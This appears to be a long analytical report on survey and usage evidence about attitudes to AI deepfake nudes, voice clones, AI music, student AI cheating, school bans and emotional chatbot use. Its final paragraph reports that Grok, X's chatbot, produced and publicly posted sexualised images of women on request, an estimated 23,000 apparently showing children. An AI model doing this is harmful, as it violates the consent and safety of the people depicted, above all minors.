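The newest figures come from Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, published in July 2026. Thorn surveyed 1,003 minors in November and December 2025 and asked the 657 aged 13 to 17 about deepfake nudes. Of these teenagers, 7% said they had seen a deepfake nude of another child or teenager, and 13% weren't sure whether they had. Four per cent said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 2% said they had made one of somebody else.

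In 2023, 11% of young people suspected that friends or classmates had made deepfake nudes, while only 2% now say that they have made one. Thorn suggests from these figures that young people may misjudge how often their peers do this, but the figures are compatible. If 2% of teenagers have made a deepfake nude and these teenagers are spread evenly among schools, a class of 30 has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. The 11% could therefore accurately reflect what pupils had noticed, or even be too low. It does not show the kind of overestimate that Dartmouth students made about AI essays.

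There is also no good evidence that victimisation has fallen. Six per cent of teenagers in the autumn 2024 survey said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, compared with 4% a year later. With roughly 700 teenagers in each survey, chance could account for the difference. Thorn's two surveys also covered different age ranges, 13 to 20 in one and 9 to 17 in the other, and the surrounding questions differed.

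The three published questions on deepfake nudes in the newest survey are all about experience, so the autumn 2024 survey is still the latest source on what young people think of the act. According to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 20% of the teenagers in the 2024 survey believed that making a deepfake nude of someone else, including another minor, was legal. Believing it is legal doesn't mean approving of it, but a law can do little to make teenagers judge the act more harshly if they don't know about the law.

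Thorn has asked about real nudes every year since 2019, but it has no long series on deepfake ones. It asks respondents how far they agree that "It's normal for people my age to share nudes with each other." The share of teenagers who agreed had been falling since the first survey, and it continued to fall from 31% in 2023 to 23% in 2025.

| Thorn's annual survey (%) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
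|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who call sharing nudes normal | 39 | 34 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| Teenagers who have shared one of themselves | 15 | 19 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Minors who have passed on someone else's without consent | 9 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

Teenagers in the series became less likely to call even the voluntary exchange of nudes normal during the two years in which AI images became easy to get. Any growth in acceptance of sexual deepfakes over that period would therefore have gone against the wider trend, and would be unlikely to come from a general loosening of attitudes to sexual images that had little to do with AI.

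Attitudes to consent also became stricter. The share of minors who blame only the person pictured when a nude is leaked has fallen from 38% in 2019 to 22%. If people judge deepfakes by their views on consent, as the study with imagined videos suggests, this change should make them less tolerant of deepfakes.

Teenagers might take "normal" to mean either common or acceptable. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of teenagers who had shared a nude of themselves rose from 15% to 22%, while the share who called it normal fell from 39% to 33%. So either teenagers did not notice that the practice was spreading, or many of them took "normal" to mean acceptable.

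Some of the latest drop may reflect better data. The 2025 report describes checks to remove bots and inattentive respondents, which the methods section of Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2024* (2025) does not mention. Such checks would especially reduce rare answers, which may help explain why the share who had passed on someone else's nude fell from 10% to 3% in a single year. The checks can't explain the fall in "normal" answers before 2025. In every year, parents recruited the children and had to consent, so teenagers from families that avoid the subject are probably missing.

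### What Americans would let AI tools do

For *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), YouGov polled 1,133 adult US citizens from 8 to 10 January 2026, during the outcry over sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot on X. Despite the title, YouGov asked whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do each of 15 things, including making sexual deepfakes.

| Should AI tools be allowed to do this? (%) | Yes | No | Don't know |
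|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on investments and finance | 40 | 35 | 23 |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27 | 49 | 22 |
| Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27 | 54 | 18 |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 18 | 63 | 17 |
| Give definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18 | 62 | 19 |
| Recommend how people should vote | 11 | 73 | 13 |
| **Generate "undressed" images of real adults, without nudity** | 9 | 80 | 10 |
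| Identify private individuals in images without their consent | 8 | 78 | 12 |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 7 | 81 | 10 |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 6 | 84 | 8 |
| Give instructions for making illegal drugs | 5 | 87 | 7 |
| **Generate "undressed" images of children, without nudity** | 4 | 90 | 4 |
| **Generate sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent** | 4 | 89 | 6 |
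| Give instructions for self-harm or encourage it | 4 | 88 | 7 |
| **Generate sexually explicit content of children** | 2 | 92 | 4 |

(The remaining 1% to 3% preferred not to say.)

In a YouGov survey, Americans judged sexually explicit deepfakes of adults as harshly as encouraging self-harm. They were slightly more tolerant of "undressed" images, which YouGov described as showing people in underwear, lingerie or bikinis. Because that question did not mention consent, some of the 9% who tolerated such images may have been thinking of people who ask for one of themselves.

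Respondents were wary of AI in general. Financial advice was the only one of the 15 uses with more supporters than opponents, and a majority would not let a chatbot give general medical information. Some of the 89% who opposed sexually explicit deepfakes would probably have opposed almost any use on the list. But opposition to sexual content made without consent was 26 points higher than opposition to realistic images of public figures, which 18% would allow, so people clearly object to more than the technology.

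The question was about tools, so the answers don't measure what people think of someone who uses one. A respondent might want companies to block these images but not mind that a friend had looked at one, or might condemn the friend but distrust any rule about what software may produce.

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for the poll, but that applies to answers near 50%. For an answer of 4%, the margin is about 1.5 points, so a later poll of the same size could detect a rise to 7% but could hardly detect a fall.

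### The question to ask again

These surveys asked different questions of different groups, so their results do not show a trend in tolerance. In autumn 2024, 16% of young Americans surveyed saw no harm in such deepfakes or said that it depended. In April 2025, 25% of people surveyed in England and Wales accepted a group of acts or were neutral about them. In January 2026, 4% of American adults surveyed would allow a tool to make the images.

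The answer options also affect the comparison. YouGov offered "don't know", which 6% chose for sexually explicit content of adults, while Crest counted neutral answers. Including the "don't know" answers, 10% of YouGov's respondents did not oppose such content, well below Crest's 25%. The surveys are too different to show whether the rest of the gap comes from the country, the date or the wording.

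The quickest way to get a trend would be to repeat the question Umbach and colleagues asked, whether viewing, making and sharing sexual deepfakes should be crimes. The question has a baseline in ten countries from before most people knew about the subject, and it separates acts that people judge differently. It also covers real intimate images, so researchers could distinguish a change in attitudes to deepfakes from a general change in support for punishment. If people had come to tolerate deepfakes in particular, the 0.27-point gap between posting a real image and sharing a fake one would widen.

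New laws may change the answers to this question, since people often think that whatever is already a crime should be one. Researchers should therefore also repeat the statement that people shouldn't get upset, which does not mention the law. Each country's average was precise enough that a second survey of the same size could detect a change of about a tenth of a point, which is what would happen if two people in every hundred switched from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing.

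Both questions measure personal attitudes. Measuring the injunctive norm would require a question such as "Would most people your age think it acceptable to make a sexual image of someone without their consent?" None of these surveys reports answers to such a question, so they don't show whether people who privately object to sexual deepfakes realise how many others do too.

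## Surveys on voice cloning and other copied likenesses

Large majorities condemn sexual deepfakes, but many people accept some other reasons for copying faces and voices. For example, in 2021 a start-up worked with the American actor Val Kilmer, whose speech had been damaged by throat cancer, to rebuild his voice from old recordings and help him speak. Kilmer died in 2025, and in December 2026 a production company released a clip from a historical epic that features an AI-generated version of him, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026).

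There is less evidence on copied likenesses than on any of the other three behaviours. Most of the polls cover synthetic voices, AI films or AI music in general, and few cover copying a particular person. Pollsters have repeated some questions, but the earliest series starts in October 2025, almost three years after voice cloning became a consumer product. The polls can therefore show which uses people mind most and whether opinion has moved in the past year, but not whether people were more or less tolerant before mass exposure.

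### The right to one's own voice

In an August 2025 question about AI-made digital replicas, Ipsos asked Americans how far they agreed that people "should be protected from the unauthorized use of their voice and visual likeness". Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) puts agreement at 84%. In the full breakdown, 53% strongly agreed, 30% agreed, 9% were neutral, 4% disagreed and 3% strongly disagreed (figures are rounded). Support was 90% among Democrats and 84% among Republicans.

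The 84% figure is weaker evidence about voice cloning than it appears. The word "unauthorized" already implies wrongdoing, and disagreeing with the statement would mean saying that people shouldn't be protected from it. The statement also covers both voices and faces, so some respondents may have been thinking of fake nudes. Someone can want protection and still enjoy a clone of a politician singing karaoke.

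All five statements in the survey favoured rules or rights, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have raised support for each of them. Comparing the statements with one another reduces this problem. Agreement was lowest, at 75%, for a right to license one's voice and likeness for AI training. Susanna Lee, who collaborated on the survey, concluded that people are more comfortable with protection from harm than with ownership rights. But only 6% disagreed with the licensing right, compared with 7% who disagreed with protection. Neutral answers were more common for licensing, at 19% compared with 9% for protection, so the lower support seems to reflect Americans who have no view yet rather than greater opposition.

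### Dubbing, narration and whole performances

Pollsters have asked about specific uses most often in film. *Do Britons care if a film uses artificial intelligence?* (Pheby, 2025) reports a YouGov poll of 2,002 British adults from February 2025. YouGov then asked 1,106 Americans about a longer list of uses (*AI and Filmmaking*, 2025) and asked 1,082 others about the same list six months later (*AI Usage*, 2026). The table shows the uses that involve a voice or a real actor's likeness. A dash means YouGov did not report that use.

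| Use of AI in a film (%) | Acceptable, UK, Feb 2025 | Acceptable, US, Oct 2025 | Acceptable, US, Apr 2026 | Unacceptable, US, Oct 2025 | Unacceptable, US, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbing into other languages | 58 | 52 | 55 | 27 | 28 |
| Dialogue in a language the actors don't speak | – | 45 | 45 | 33 | 36 |
| Voiceover for narration | – | 42 | 46 | 39 | 36 |
| De-ageing an actor | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
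| Small changes to a vocal performance | 29 | – | – | – | – |
| Re-creating dead actors | 23 | 18 | 20 | 59 | 55 |
| Cloning a whole vocal performance | 16 | – | – | – | – |

(The British question on dead actors also covered "unavailable" ones.)

Approval falls as AI takes over more of the performance. About half of respondents accept AI dubbing, which helps a film reach audiences in other languages, but only 16% of Britons accept cloning an entire vocal performance. Pheby gives the example of James Earl Jones's cloned voice as Darth Vader in the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*. Jones had agreed to the cloning, but YouGov did not vary whether the performer had consented, so we can't tell from its figures whether consent matters to people.

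The dubbing and narration figures are a poor guide to opinion on voice clones made with consent. An AI dub can use a clone of the original actor's voice or a stock voice that belongs to nobody, and YouGov did not specify which. None of these polls covered people who clone their own voice because illness is taking it away. Most respondents would probably approve of that use, since the speaker consents and nobody loses work, but this is a guess.

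Some of the opposition may have little to do with copying. In October 2025, Americans most strongly rejected replacing all of a film's actors with AI-generated characters, which 75% called unacceptable, even though those characters could be invented. Fewer (59%) called it unacceptable to re-create dead actors, which copies real people. Respondents may have been objecting to actors losing their jobs, or to the kind of film they expected. The age breakdown also fits a concern about jobs. Adults under 30 were less willing than those over 65 to accept AI narration (31% against 48%) but more willing to accept de-ageing (46% against 31%), which keeps the actor employed.

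Between October and April, acceptability rose for 13 of the 15 uses on the full American list, by an average of 2.8 points across all 15. This is weak evidence of a trend. The changes for the uses in the table were between 0 and 4 points, and the margin of error on each change is 5 or 6 points. The same people also answered about many uses, so a second sample that happened to be slightly friendlier to AI would have raised nearly every figure.

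YouGov also shortened the list each respondent saw, from all 15 uses in October to a random ten in April. Across the 15 uses, the share answering "unacceptable" fell by less than one percentage point on average, so most of the rise in approval came from fewer people answering "not sure". People may have been making up their minds, or they may have answered a shorter list more carefully.

### Copies of the dead

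In both polls, Americans accepted de-ageing about twice as often as re-creating dead actors, though both involve copying a real actor's face. This comparison doesn't show whether people care that the actor is alive or that the actor can consent, because only a living actor can agree to be copied.

Iwasaki concluded from a survey on digital resurrection, described in De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*, that the dead person's wishes were crucial to what respondents accepted. However, about 40% found no kind of digital resurrection socially acceptable, even when the person had expressly consented. Their objections presumably concern death itself or the technology, so consent would not remove them.

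In the same survey, 59% of respondents did not want to be digitally resurrected themselves, so at least 19% must have rejected it for themselves while accepting some form of it for others. As with AI romance, asking people only whether they would want it themselves will overstate disapproval.

Some people talk to deadbots, or griefbots, which are chatbots that imitate the speech of a particular dead person, such as a relative. According to *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), no earlier study had examined people's hands-on experience of using one. Until recently, researchers were asking for judgments about a technology that almost no members of the public had tried.

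In *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025), a survey of young Chinese people, those who used the widest range of new media were the most receptive to digital immortality on a general scale. But they were no more favourable than the others when describing their reactions to particular scenarios. People who are comfortable with new technology may approve of the idea in the abstract and still recoil from a specific copy. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether the media use or the receptiveness came first.

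The purpose of the copy matters too. *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* draws on 69 interviews. Most people interviewed wanted some kind of governance but disagreed on what kind. The principles that emerged included respect for the dignity of the dead and rules proportionate to the copy's purpose. The comic videos that spread after OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025 are hard to judge by either principle. AFP's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025) describes videos of Queen Elizabeth II praising cheese puffs and Pope John Paul II trying to skateboard. Viewers are unlikely to be deceived, but neither the queen nor the pope could have agreed to be shown this way.

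### Disclosure and purpose in advertising

Most people want to know when a voice or face is synthetic. In the Boston University survey, 84% agreed that AI-generated content on social media should carry clear labels and watermarks. YouGov (2026) polled 2,012 British adults in July 2026, and 94% thought companies should disclose the use of AI-generated actors in advertisements.

Even with disclosure, though, most Americans object to AI-generated people or voices in advertising. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 75% accepted businesses using AI to brainstorm or draft advertisements if they clearly disclosed it, but 62% said it was unacceptable to create people or voices with AI even when the business disclosed it. Gallup did not ask the same question without the disclosure, so the survey can't show how many people disclosure persuades.

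By then, 79% of the Americans surveyed had seen an advertisement that looked AI-made in the previous 30 days. In Britain, 69% had seen AI-generated actors online, and 76% of that group disliked them.

British opinion of AI actors depended heavily on their purpose. YouGov found that 45% accepted them for humour and 44% as background characters, but only 23% for demonstrating a product, 7% for promoting financial claims and 6% for health claims. An actor used for humour could have the same synthetic face and voice as one making health claims, but viewers stand to lose something if they trust the health claims. AI actors need not copy a real person, so the results are better evidence of attitudes to deception than of attitudes to rights over a likeness.

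### Jokes, campaigns and fraud

Evidence on parody of real people is mostly indirect. The American study of imagined videos found that people were more accepting of a synthetic video of themselves if its purpose was to entertain, and the British advertising poll is consistent with this. But in YouGov's January 2026 poll, only 18% of Americans would let AI tools generate realistic images of public figures. In April 21% would, but the rise could be due to chance. The question did not mention a purpose, so respondents could have been thinking of a joke about a senator or a faked confession. Support might be much higher for an obvious parody.

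Demand for rules is strongest for political deception. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters about proposed laws on deepfakes, including a ban on campaign advertisements that use them to show an opponent saying something they never said. More than eight in ten Republicans and eight in ten Democrats supported the ban. Respondents first read a briefing and arguments on both sides, so their answers are better evidence than answers to a quick question that invites a yes. However, the results describe informed voters, and most voters never read such a briefing.

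Robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024. *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Fairclough and Blank, 2024) reports a poll that the progressive group Data for Progress began on 31 January. More than three-quarters of voters were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes in that year's election. There is no matching poll from before the calls, so we can't tell how much of this concern they caused.

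Voters who worry about deepfakes in politics, or want them banned, can still vote for a candidate who used one, particularly if the alternative is the other party. An experimenter could measure the norm among voters by showing a random half of them a candidate's advertisement with a cloned voice and the rest the same message without it, then comparing support for the candidate. Telling some of those who heard the cloned voice that it was a clone would separate the effect of hearing it from the effect of knowing it was cloned.

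Surveys on voice-cloning fraud would be more useful if they asked whether scams make people less tolerant of harmless clones. Asking whether it is acceptable to clone a daughter's voice and ring her parents for money would show little about attitudes to cloning, because nearly everyone would object to the theft. In the April 2026 poll, only 31% of Americans thought they could always or usually tell a real voice from an AI one. People who doubt they can tell the difference have a reason to object to cloning in general, even if they like the parody songs.

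### AI music: many uploads, few listeners

Music has the best records of both supply and opinion. Most come from Deezer, a French streaming service that detects fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer was receiving about 50,000 of these tracks a day in November 2025 (Deezer, 2025) and nearly 90,000 by October 2026, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms* gives a figure from between those dates.

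| Fully AI-generated music on Deezer | November 2025 | Mid-2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks uploaded per day | 50,000 | nearly 75,000 | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of all daily uploads | 34% | 44% | over 50% on peak days |
| Share of streams | about 0.5% | – | 1–3% |

Deezer sells its detection technology, so it has an interest in showing that AI music is widespread. But Euronews' *Une étude révèle que près de 40 % de la musique* (2026) reports a study that found AI was used in nearly 40% of the music released in July 2026. That figure includes songs made only partly with AI, so it can't confirm Deezer's number, though it suggests the growth is real.

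The small share of streams that go to AI tracks overstates how much people listen to them. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties. If that rate still applied in 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Several factors besides disapproval could help explain why AI tracks make up half of uploads but only 1–3% of streams. Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners are less likely to come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of older music, and many human-made tracks find hardly any listeners either. Uploaders who plan to play their own tracks with bots are not looking for an audience. Upload numbers cannot be used as a sign of acceptance either, because they could double while the number of people who want to hear AI music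 stayed the same.

Many people also hear AI music without knowing it. Deezer (2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services that October, 57% had at least one. Even a very small share of AI music could produce a figure that high. If one track in every 1,000 were AI-generated and listeners each saved 1,000 tracks at random, 63% would have at least one. People can hardly get used to something they don't notice, so such exposure probably does little to change the norm.

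Deezer's survey is the longest-running repeated measure here, though it has only two waves. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries in October 2025 and again for the 2026 edition. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) gives some of the second wave's results.

| Deezer and Ipsos, eight countries (%) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI at least a few times | 72 | 84 |
| Have never listened to fully AI-generated music | 39 | 32 |
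| Would listen to it once, out of curiosity* | 66 | 61 |
| Would skip it without listening* | 40 | 43 |
| Would like to filter it out* | 45 | 41 |
| Think it should carry a clear label | 80 | 80 |
| Think AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music | 64 | 67 |
| Think it threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70 | 69 |

(*Streaming users only.)

Exposure rose and curiosity fell, but the other answers changed little and not all in the same direction. More people said they would skip AI music, and fewer wanted a filter. The answers are somewhat inconsistent, since in both years the shares who would listen once and who would skip without listening add up to more than 100%. The share who wanted labels stayed at 80%. In 2026 people wanted them on AI-assisted tracks too, though Deezer's chief executive told Reuters that these remain harder to detect (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter*).

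Opinion changed more sharply in the United States than the average suggests. The share of Americans who saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell from 54% to 37% in a year, a drop that sampling error can't plausibly explain. It brought them close to the eight-country average of 35%, so they seem to have lost an unusual enthusiasm rather than become unusually hostile. In Germany, the share who believed they had heard fully AI-generated music rose from 36% to 50%, while the share who expected it to become popular fell from 46% to 33%. Expecting music to become popular isn't the same as liking it, but people who had come to like it would be unlikely to grow so much more doubtful of its prospects.

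Most of these questions concern synthetic music in general, and a fully AI-generated song need not imitate any real singer. The question closest to voice cloning was in the German part of the 2026 survey, where 57% said it would be unacceptable for their favourite act to use a voice that was not its own. In the same survey, 54% objected to a whole song with little human involvement, while 43% accepted AI in production work such as mixing. The voice question does not specify whose voice the act would use or whether that person had agreed. It also does not cover cases like "Heart on My Sleeve", the song that made voice cloning famous, in which an outsider cloned the voices of two stars without permission.

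## Usage records, misconduct cases and changing rules

Nearly all the evidence reported so far is based on what people told pollsters. Universities, police, hotlines and AI companies also keep records, which have different weaknesses. A count can rise because people do more of something or because someone starts looking for it, and a new rule can cause both at once.

### Proven cases at UK universities

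The most quoted figure on AI cheating comes from The Guardian's freedom-of-information requests to 155 UK universities, of which 131 replied. According to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025), universities confirmed 5.1 cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before.

| Confirmed cases per 1,000 students | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 (projected) |
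|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse | – | 1.6 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Plagiarism | 19.0 | – | 15.2 | 8.5 |
| Both | 19.0 | – | 20.3 | 16.0 |

(The sums are simple additions and assume no AI cases in 2019–20, before ChatGPT.)

AI cases tripled in a year, but the total number of misconduct cases in 2023–24 was close to the total before chatbots. Much of the rise may be plagiarism in a new form. A student who once copied from a website can now ask a chatbot for fresh wording, and the misconduct panel records it as an AI case instead of plagiarism.

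The rate also covers only roughly half of UK university students, since nearly 7,000 cases at 5.1 per 1,000 implies a total of about 1.4 million students. The rest presumably attend universities that did not reply or could not identify their AI cases.

Many universities could not say how many of their misconduct cases involved AI. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) reports the results of requests to all 24 members of the Russell Group, an association of research universities. Suspected cases rose in a year from 6 to 92 at Sheffield and from 10 to 89 at Queen Mary, while Queen's University Belfast reported none in either year. Southampton did not identify AI cases separately. The University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why AI cases can be hard to count.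 The university had 1,473 confirmed cases over six years under a single regulation covering plagiarism, collusion and contract cheating. Staff would have needed 245.5 hours to read the files and find those involving AI, and the law let the university refuse any request that took more than 18 hours.

One vigilant department can also change a small count noticeably. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 2 proven cases in 2023–24 and 12 in 2024–25, one of which ended in expulsion. A single faculty accounted for 8 of the 14 allegations in the second year. In Scotland, the BBC's *Are Scottish students using AI to cheat their way to a degree?* found that universities had accused more than 600 students of misusing AI in a year, a rise of 121%. About two in five were at Stirling, far more than its share of Scottish students, which probably reflects how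 Stirling handles suspicions more than how its students behave.

Proven cases are few compared with what students admit. The share who told HEPI they had handed in unedited AI text was 3% in November 2023 and 8% in December 2024. If the true share during 2023–24 lay between those figures, universities confirmed roughly one case for every six to sixteen students who had done so. The comparison is loose, because one student can generate several cases and some cases involve edited text, but a student weighing the risk would still have found it low. Researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written answers to their own university's assessments, and 94% went undetected.

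### What the detectors count

Turnitin, which sells software for checking student work, added an AI detector in April 2023. Prothero (2024) reports that about 3 in 100 of the more than 200 million assignments checked in its first year were mostly AI-written. That share had barely changed since the previous summer, and Turnitin's chief product officer spoke of a "steady state".

Turnitin (2026) found that 14.8% of English-language submissions between October 2025 and February 2026 were at least 80% AI-generated, compared with 3.3% between April and August 2023. But the later figure comes from a newer version of the detector, so the increase reflects both more AI writing and better detection. Turnitin could separate the two effects by running the new version on the 2023 submissions.

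The mix of institutions may have changed too. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports American universities turning away from AI detectors, and those that gave them up may differ from those that kept them. In Britain, according to the student newspaper Roar News, the higher education ombudsman upheld a series of complaints about universities that had relied too heavily on detectors, and warned other universities about the software's limitations.

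Even so, Turnitin's figures are hard to reconcile with the surveys. In Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), the share of papers with more than 80% AI text was 19.4% in the United States, 10.2% in Australia and 9.8% in the UK. In HEPI's 2026 survey, between 17% and 29% of UK undergraduates had *ever* handed in AI text they had not edited personally. If all students submit equally many papers, those students would have to produce between a third and three-fifths of their papers this way to reach the UK's 9.8%. That seems too high for a group that includes students who did it only once. Students probably under-report, and the detector probably also flags text that they have reworked themselves.

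Researchers can study the wording of texts instead of using AI detectors. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* describes an analysis of 4,820 student reports from a ten-year period, totalling 17 million words. After 2022 the writing became more formal and positive in tone and its vocabulary widened, but grades stayed the same. Reports from before ChatGPT's release changed in similar ways when the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them.

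Use of words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "intricate", rose sharply until 2024 and then collapsed in 2025. This drop alone does not show that students stopped using AI. The researchers suggest that students had begun to remove the telltale words. If so, students still expected someone to disapprove, and this injunctive norm was affecting how they wrote. Alternatively, newer chatbots may use those words less.

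Usage logs are the most direct record of behaviour. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the entire ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university. Their use fell during spring break, the summer of 2023 and the December holidays, so coursework evidently drove much of it. The logs omit anything the students typed into other tools and don't show whether their lecturers had allowed what they were doing. The students volunteered in response to a flyer and received $10, so they can't be assumed to represent other students.

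### Schools that banned chatbots twice

Rules are easier to date than behaviour, and in education they have changed direction more than once.

| Date | Institution | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | Los Angeles schools | Ban on ChatGPT |
| Jan 2023 | New York City schools | ChatGPT blocked on school devices and networks |
| Feb 2023 | University of Hong Kong | Students barred from AI tools |
| May 2023 | New York City schools | Chancellor drops the hostile line |
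| Aug 2023 | University of Hong Kong | Ban lifted; free access from September |
| Sept 2025 | University of Oxford | ChatGPT Edu for all staff and students |
| Sept 2026 | New York City schools | No generative AI for pupils up to 8th grade, for one year |
| Sept 2026 | Los Angeles schools | No generative AI on district devices for any pupil, for one year |

The first bans lasted months. RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023) quotes a vice-president of the University of Hong Kong who said of ChatGPT, "We know it's the future". The university then gave students free access, but Chen, a reporter at the South China Morning Post, noted a limit of 20 prompts a month. Two years later, the University of Oxford's *Oxford becomes first UK university to offer ChatGPT Edu* (2025) announced the service without presenting it as a concession.

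Universities therefore went from banning AI to providing it in under three years, while student approval of AI-written essays stayed low. Most of the uses universities came to permit were ones students already accepted, such as having AI explain a concept.

University policies also sound more relaxed than they are. *What UK university AI policies actually do* (Illingworth, 2026) covers 163 institutions, 96 of which had AI policies that the public could read. A program that counted keywords classed 83 of the 96 policies as mainly about education. Illingworth then closely read 19, chosen for variety, and judged that 8 were really about detecting misconduct and that 4 more used the language of learning only on the surface. Liverpool's policy, for example, treats a student's refusal to declare AI use as a possible sign of concealment.

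A declaration rule could still change the norm in a way that a ban can't, because a ban hides use and leaves students guessing what their classmates do. If a university published the totals from its declarations, students would know more about how their classmates use AI, at least for the uses people are willing to declare. By November 2026, Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) found that misconduct procedures at all 140 UK universities were relying more on declarations, oral examinations and admissions.

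Telling students not to use AI seems to have some effect. In a survey of more than 6,000 UK students, reported in Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026), 67% of those who used AI said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to. Students who break such rules would be inclined to give the same answer, so the figure may overstate compliance.

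According to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026), the bans of September 2026 came from pressure by coalitions of parents, teachers and pupils who worried more about learning and mental health than about cheating. New York had proposed a permissive draft in March that left most decisions to teachers, but its chancellor withdrew it after a backlash. The final policy, set out in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system, and lets teachers keep using AI to plan lessons. Los Angeles had previously allowed pupils aged 13 and over to use approved tools once they had taken a course in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive.

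These rules don't measure parents' opinion, because school boards hear from the parents who turn up. In autumn 2025, 58% of American parents of teenagers were okay with their teen using a chatbot for schoolwork. That survey left out parents of the younger children whom New York's ban mostly affects, but the Los Angeles ban includes teenagers and is stricter than most of the surveyed parents would have asked for.

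### Emotional conversations in company data

AI companies can see what people type to chatbots, and their figures for emotional use are low. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional or personal, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In a study OpenAI published that September, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and roleplay for 0.4%.

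These figures are compatible with Pew's finding that 20% of chatbot users turn to chatbots for emotional support, because Pew counted people and the companies counted conversations or messages. If 20% of Claude's users did so, and everyone talked to it equally often, 2.9% would mean that about one in seven of those people's conversations was emotional. The small shares still amount to many messages, since ChatGPT was handling around 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025 and 1.9% of that is nearly 50 million.

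The companies' figures also miss some use of AI for companionship. Both come from general-purpose chatbots, so they exclude apps that people install specifically for that purpose. A classifier that sorts messages by topic will label a lonely man's nightly chat about football as sport, even if he is chatting for companionship.

The strictest rules on companion chatbots concern children, though some cover users of every age. On 25 November 2025, Character.AI, which was facing lawsuits from bereaved families, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A New York State law in force since November 2025 requires companion apps to remind all users that they are not talking to a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California passed a similar law in October 2025 that also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors,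 every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. New York City's schools barred companion chatbots in every grade, even those where they allow other AI.

Character.AI's ban is close to a natural experiment. A few weeks before it, 9% of American teenagers told Pew that they used the service, and repeating the question would show whether fewer do now. But a fall would not show that they had stopped confiding in chatbots, because a 15-year-old can give a false date of birth or move to ChatGPT, where the same conversation would not count as companion use in most records.

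### Reports, traffic and the Grok images

Police figures on sexual deepfakes depend heavily on public attention. South Korean police recorded 180 cases in 2023 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024. Late that August, news broke of Telegram groups in which people traded fake nudes of classmates and teachers, and the police began a crackdown. The total for 2024 was 1,202, so about 900 cases came in the last five months. The increase probably came from victims learning what had happened to them and that the police would listen, since offenders can't have become that much more active so suddenly.

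Hotline counts can be more misleading. The American clearing house for child abuse reports, NCMEC, logged 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than 400,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg later found that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned abuse images the company had discovered in data collected for training AI. Those reports are almost no help in estimating how many people were making new images.

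Traffic to "nudify" sites, which alter photographs to make people appear naked, is a better guide to demand. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such providers in September 2023. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, estimated an average of 18.5 million visitors a month to 85 sites in the first half of 2025. The lower figure may not reflect a decline, because the lists of sites differ and much of the activity takes place in messaging apps, where no one can count visitors. Some visitors may also be journalists or worried parents rather than users.

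Around the start of 2026, people on X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, to put her in a bikini, and that Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate does not show how many of the pictures were of real people who had not agreed.

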